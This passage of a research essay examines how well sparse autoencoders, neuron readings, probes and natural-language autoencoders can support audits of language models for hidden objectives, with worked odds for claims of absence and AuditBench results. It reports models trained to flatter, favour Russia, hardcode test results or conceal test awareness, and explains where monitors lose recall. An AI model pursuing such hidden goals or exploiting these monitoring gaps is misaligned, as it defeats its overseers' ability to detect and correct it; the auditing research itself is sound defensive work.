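The published tests of these designs don't include a concept like factuality, whose direction or sign has been seen to change with the conversation. The graph experiment with Temporal Feature Analysis comes closest, since the prompt alone determines how the words relate, but it didn't test whether one unit recognises a concept in several contexts. In the SASA test, the direction changes with the particular day or month, and the injection test changes only the distance from the original text. The other designs have been tested on less similar proxies, such as spelling, word senses and exam subjects. Lee and colleagues did test matched dictionaries for images and captions on concepts with different directions, but in a model with separate networks for images and captions.

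If the directions differ between contexts, SASA has the most suitable structure, but matched dictionaries for each context are supported by the most direct evidence. If the direction is stable and a more specific latent fires in place of the general one, a Matryoshka SAE is the simpler choice. In either case, the auditor should also train an ordinary SAE on the same data at the same sparsity and compare its recall with the chosen method's in each context.

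| Failure found | Design | Main evidence | Cost | Closest test of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific latent silences a general one | Matryoshka SAE | Parent latents keep firing in a synthetic hierarchy; less absorption in Gemma 2 2B | Slightly worse reconstruction; probably some hedging | Proxy: features that imply one another |
| A latent blends concepts | Joint training with a meta-SAE | Label scores up 7.6% in GPT-2 large | Squared error up 9.3%; may split useful latents | Proxy: senses of a word |
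| A concept fills a subspace | SASA | Absorption of 0.046, against 0.114 for TopK | No ready labels inside a block; may merge related concepts | Proxy: direction varies with value |
| Earlier text determines the representation | Temporal Feature Analysis | Recovers a graph given in the prompt; edits work for 4 of 9 nodes | Dense predicted part; large attention layer; unstable training | Near test: relations set by the prompt |
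| Latents flicker between tokens | Temporal SAE | Better probing for subject and passage | Can lose syntax; may separate one concept by text | Proxy: exam subjects |
| A signal fades with distance | Persistent SAE | Slow states retain an injection signal for up to 350 tokens | Less sparse states; slow latents harder to label | Partial test: same content, later position |
| A property is spread over a turn | Turn-averaged SAE | Wins 87.9% of comparisons for completeness | Loses single tokens and brief content | Proxy: reconstruction of user and assistant turns |

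## What an audit can conclude from a dictionary

Auditors can use a dictionary to search for behaviours that nobody has thought of, to monitor a model for a known concept, or to claim that a concept is absent. Context matters least in a search, because a latent that misses most of a concept's occurrences may still fire once, which is enough to make an auditor look further. A monitor built on the same latent will work in some contexts and not in others, which is tolerable if the auditor knows the latent's recall in each. A claim of absence depends entirely on the latent not firing, so it is only as reliable as the latent's recall in the contexts where the concept might appear.

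In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review 21 governance instruments and argue that such rules now assume there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. Seth and Sankarapu add that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to provide it alone.

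### How much a silent latent proves

The invented deception latent had a recall of 95% in prose, 30% in chat transcripts and 5% in role-play. Suppose an auditor runs it on 20 role-play passages, and the model would represent deception in all of them if it had the behaviour in question. The latent never fires. With recall $r$ and $n$ passages, the chance of missing every one is

$$(1-r)^n = 0.95^{20} = 0.36,$$

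provided the misses are independent. If the latent has no false alarms, silence is certain when the concept is absent, so the result favours absence by only 1 to 0.36, or 2.8 to 1. An auditor who started out thinking the behaviour as likely as not should still give it a 26% chance.

An auditor who used the latent's overall recall of 66.5% would instead calculate that the same lack of activation favours absence by about 3 billion to 1.

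Auditors also seldom know that the concept would appear in every passage. These are the odds in favour of absence after 20 silent passages:

| Context | Recall | If every passage would contain the concept | If each passage had a 10% chance of containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 95% | Overwhelming | 7.4 to 1 |
| Chat | 30% | 1,250 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Role-play | 5% | 2.8 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

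To reach 20 to 1 in role-play, the auditor would need the feature to stay inactive on 59 passages in the better case and about 600 in the worse one.

Even these figures overstate the evidence if the 20 passages are variations on one story, because the latent may miss them all for the same reason. If it fires on either all of them or none, the odds fall to 1.05 to 1. The 5% recall estimate also came from only 5 firings in 100 role-plays, so the true recall could be anywhere between roughly 2% and 11%, which puts the odds between 1.5 to 1 and 10 to 1. If the latent also fires on 1% of passages without the concept, odds of 2.8 to 1 fall to 2.3 to 1. If it fires on 5% of them, it fires equally often with and without the concept, so its failure to fire provides no evidence.

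### What audits with dictionaries have achieved

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They then asked four teams to find the objective, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). SAEs were one tool among several, though, and Seth and Sankarapu contrast teams that had interpretability tools with a team that had no access to the data. Access to the data may explain as much of the difference in results as the dictionaries do.

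Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing auditing tools directly. They made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. All of them also received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each target, using one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

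| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
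| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the agent averaged 46.9% with the five tools that use activations, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. The strongest of the five, however, were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations, and a form of steering. On models with the stronger training, the five tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

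An SAE clearly helped in one case, where the target model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 of 16 with the SAE, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. SAE latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from many models, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the latents were relevant to the behaviour.

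In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed a relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that the gap between giving an agent a technique and giving it a tool it can use well may narrow as agents become more capable.

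Running the SAE on activations from 50 generic prompts also limited what it could find. One target model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped there, probably because nothing in the generic prompts suggested that the user was such a researcher. A better dictionary wouldn't have solved this. The tool that did help had the model write user messages. The invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could see which context to test.

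### Probes and partly random dictionaries

An auditor who wants to monitor a known concept can collect labelled examples and train a probe, so a dictionary should be compared with a probe. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and another that reached a similar conclusion about automatically labelled latents for deception. They also describe linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Probes can also fail in new contexts, as when the factuality probes flipped during a conversation, but retraining a probe takes far fewer resources than retraining a dictionary.

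Low recall makes a monitor miss more deception, and it also lowers the share of its alarms that are true. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises about ten false alarms for each true one if its recall is 95%, and about 200 if its recall is 5%. At 200 to one, reviewers will probably stop reading the alarms.

Developers have a growing need for such monitors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring internal states, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probe-based monitors for a known concept.

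Fully trained dictionaries have also scored only slightly higher than dictionaries whose training was restricted. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested partly random SAEs, including "soft-frozen" ones, whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Soft-frozen BatchTopK latents scored 0.88 for how well their labels predict when they fire, compared with 0.90 after full training.

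Soft-frozen directions aren't very random, however. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to its starting point, far more than chance alone would give. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random values scored lower on a test of editing facts, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. So training achieves something, but it barely changes label scores or single-latent accuracy. The researchers call their findings a critique of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. For an auditor, a convincing label or good accuracy on familiar examples is therefore weak evidence that a latent captures a concept, even before the context changes.

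One reply to these comparisons is that dictionaries are for discovery, so detection is the wrong test. A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find, while a dictionary offers thousands of candidates without labels. Low recall can also be enough for a search. If its misses are independent, a latent with 5% recall has a 99.4% chance of firing at least once across 100 passages that contain the concept.

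This reply is a good argument for using dictionaries early in an audit, but an auditor still has to notice when a relevant latent fires. The AuditBench tool took the 50 strongest latents at every token, which would make 50,000 entries before filtering if its 50 prompts had 20 tokens each. The regulation case supports the reply, but the hardcoding case shows its limit. The reply also doesn't justify concluding that something is absent from the model, because the lack of a relevant firing may prove nothing.

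### When the model changes

A dictionary describes the activations of the model it was trained on. If developers fine-tune that model or quantise it (round its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory and compute), the activations change and the dictionary describes them less accurately. AuditBench's dictionary may have had this problem, because Goodfire built it for the original Llama 3.3 70B and the researchers added the hidden behaviours later.

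In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same SAE to Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding. A latent counted as surviving if its activations on the same tokens before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived |
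|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than before, but nearly a fifth of the latents no longer passed the test. Most of the failures at 6 and 7 bits were mild, with correlations above 0.5. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods would probably do less damage. But the test covered only latents that fire on more than one token in 1,000, so it may have left out many that an auditor cares about.

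A latent's activations before and after rounding can also correlate highly even if the latent no longer fires in one whole context. If a rare latent fires with constant strength and rounding removes a share $m$ of its firings, the correlation is about $\sqrt{1-m}$. When role-play accounts for 10% of the firings, the latent can lose all of them and still have a correlation of about 0.95. An auditor should therefore measure recall in each context again on the rounded model.

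Refitting a dictionary to a changed model may restore its reconstruction without restoring its individual latents. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models on their own output for five generations, and trained control models on real text for the same number of steps. The original SAEs reconstructed the self-trained models' activations progressively worse than the controls' activations, and further training of the SAEs closed most of that gap. In Pythia 160M, however, probes on the best one or few latents still did worse than in the control, while probes on all the latents did about as well, because the information was still there but spread over more latents. In Gemma 2 2B, further training mostly repaired the single latents too, although results on some tests that remove latents remained worse.

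Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified linear autoencoder. If $W$ holds its perpendicular decoder directions and $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so the rotated directions give exactly the same reconstruction, but the code changes from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. Suppose a deception latent has strength 1 and another latent has strength 0. After a 45° rotation both have strength 0.71. A probe on the pair can recover the original value, but a monitor that waits for either latent to exceed 0.8 never fires. Sparsity gives a real SAE some reason to undo such a rotation, since the new code sums to 1.41 instead of 1, so the argument shows what can happen and not what must.

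Training a model on its own output is harsher than most fine-tuning. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its control. Gupte and colleagues measured damage relative to models trained further on real text, so their figures don't show how much ordinary training harms a dictionary. They mention earlier work in which SAEs often transferred from a base model to its chat version, so a dictionary trained on an earlier version of a model isn't necessarily useless.

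Another approach reuses one dictionary for many models. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four models and fitted only a new linear decoder for a fifth. They then trained a small SAE on what the shared dictionary failed to reconstruct. When they gave the fifth model a hidden objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the top-ranked latent in this second SAE matched the objective in all six test runs.

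This method is a promising way to search a modified model, but it is less useful for showing that nothing is there. The shared dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained in one new model and 73% in the other. Much of that unexplained variance must be ordinary content, which an auditor would have to label from scratch.

### Reading the model's own neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that auditors could skip the learned dictionary and read neurons. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a block of neurons called an MLP, which adds

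$$\sum_i n_i(x)\, w_i$$

to the residual stream. The strength $n_i$ depends on the input, while the vector $w_i$ is part of the model's weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A latent has the same form, but the model really does add the neuron's vector. An auditor can remove a neuron without first replacing the activation with a reconstruction.

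Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seem to respond to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both when neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Reading a neuron's output can thus reveal what stays the same across contexts when the texts that activate it have little in common.

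Other work suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. That estimate depends on how far into the weak activations one looks.

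*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. It could also predict the strength of strong firings at each token well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. But random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions work best for strong firings. The evidence for them is not good when a neuron fires weakly, as one might on deception in a role-play.

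Shone and Dunlap report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had added, including backdoors. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which suggests that neuron labels may become outdated more slowly than one would fear. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an audit that finds no sign of such knowledge may not show that it is gone.

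Using neurons instead of dictionary features avoids the context problems that come from training a dictionary. No sparsity penalty applied afterwards can split or absorb a neuron, and nobody has to choose a training set for a dictionary. But each neuron still adds a fixed vector, so if the direction of deception differs between prose and chat, the model has to produce it with different neurons or different proportions of the same ones. The auditor therefore still has to look for a group of neurons rather than a single one. Attention can also copy a concept from an earlier token, so the activation can contain the concept even when no neuron for it fires at that position.

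The groups may be larger in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as before. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Audits therefore need to measure recall by context for neurons as much as for latents, and published detection results don't yet include this measurement.

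### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder replaces the code with text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first copy gets a higher reward when the second copy's reconstruction is closer to the original. The trained systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because the researchers first trained the system on summaries and then penalised it for drifting from that style.

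Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model thought the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

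In a separate experiment, auditing agents investigated the model from the 2025 audit, which had a hidden objective. Agents that could read these descriptions found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than the baselines did. They could succeed without the model's training data, so this experiment is better evidence for an interpretability tool than the original contest between teams.

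Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can make false specific claims about the input even when they get the general theme right. A description produced from a text about a dynasty, for instance, might name a king the text doesn't mention. Claims that recur on neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers also changed a planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time, which shows that the descriptions have some connection to what the model does.

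In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a successful reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could identify the activation and still describe it wrongly. They accept that the measure of test awareness changes as expected when prompts become more realistic, but point out that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. Independent checks, like the discovery of the faulty data, answer the objection in particular cases but don't establish how reliable an unchecked description is.

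In principle, this method handles context better than any fixed dictionary. The model that writes the description reads the whole activation, so it can learn to use the word "deception" for two directions 60° apart. But it has to learn this from its training text, which resembled ordinary pretraining data and may have included few long role-plays. It could also infer deception from the genre of a story even if the audited model doesn't represent deception.

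Something like absorption probably happens here too. The second copy may be able to rebuild the deception part of an activation from "a con artist's phone call", so the description can leave out any mention of deception, and a keyword search would miss it. The context problem has moved from the dictionary to the describer's training, where it may be smaller but is harder to inspect. Each system also covers only one layer.

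Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might treat a missing explanation as exoneration. The silence calculation also applies here. Until someone measures, for each context, how often the descriptions mention a concept that is present, an auditor can't use an omission to estimate the odds that the concept is absent.

### What to report

A reader can judge an audit's conclusions if the auditor reports the following:

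1. **Model and dictionary.** Give the exact weights and numerical precision of the model, the layer, and the version of the dictionary. If the deployed model differs from the one tested, repeat the measurements on the deployed one.
2. **Contexts tested.** State how many passages with and without the concept came from each context, and name the contexts of use that the audit left out.
3. **Recall in each context.** Add the uncertainty, the false alarm rate and the recall of a probe on the same passages.
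4. **Latent groups used.** List the latents, how the auditor found them, and which contexts the auditor used to choose them. Measure recall on other passages, including at least one context that played no part in the choice.
5. **Effect tests.** Say which outcome the auditor measured, how removing the group changed it in each context, and how much removing a comparable random group did.
6. **Claim supported.** Say whether the result is a lead from a search, the performance of a monitor, or a claim of absence. For absence, give the number of independent passages, the share likely to contain the concept if the model has it, and the resulting odds.

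With these details, the auditor could claim that the invented latent detects most deception in prose but less than a third in chat. The auditor would report the 20 role-plays in which the latent did not fire with odds of 2.8 to 1 at best.
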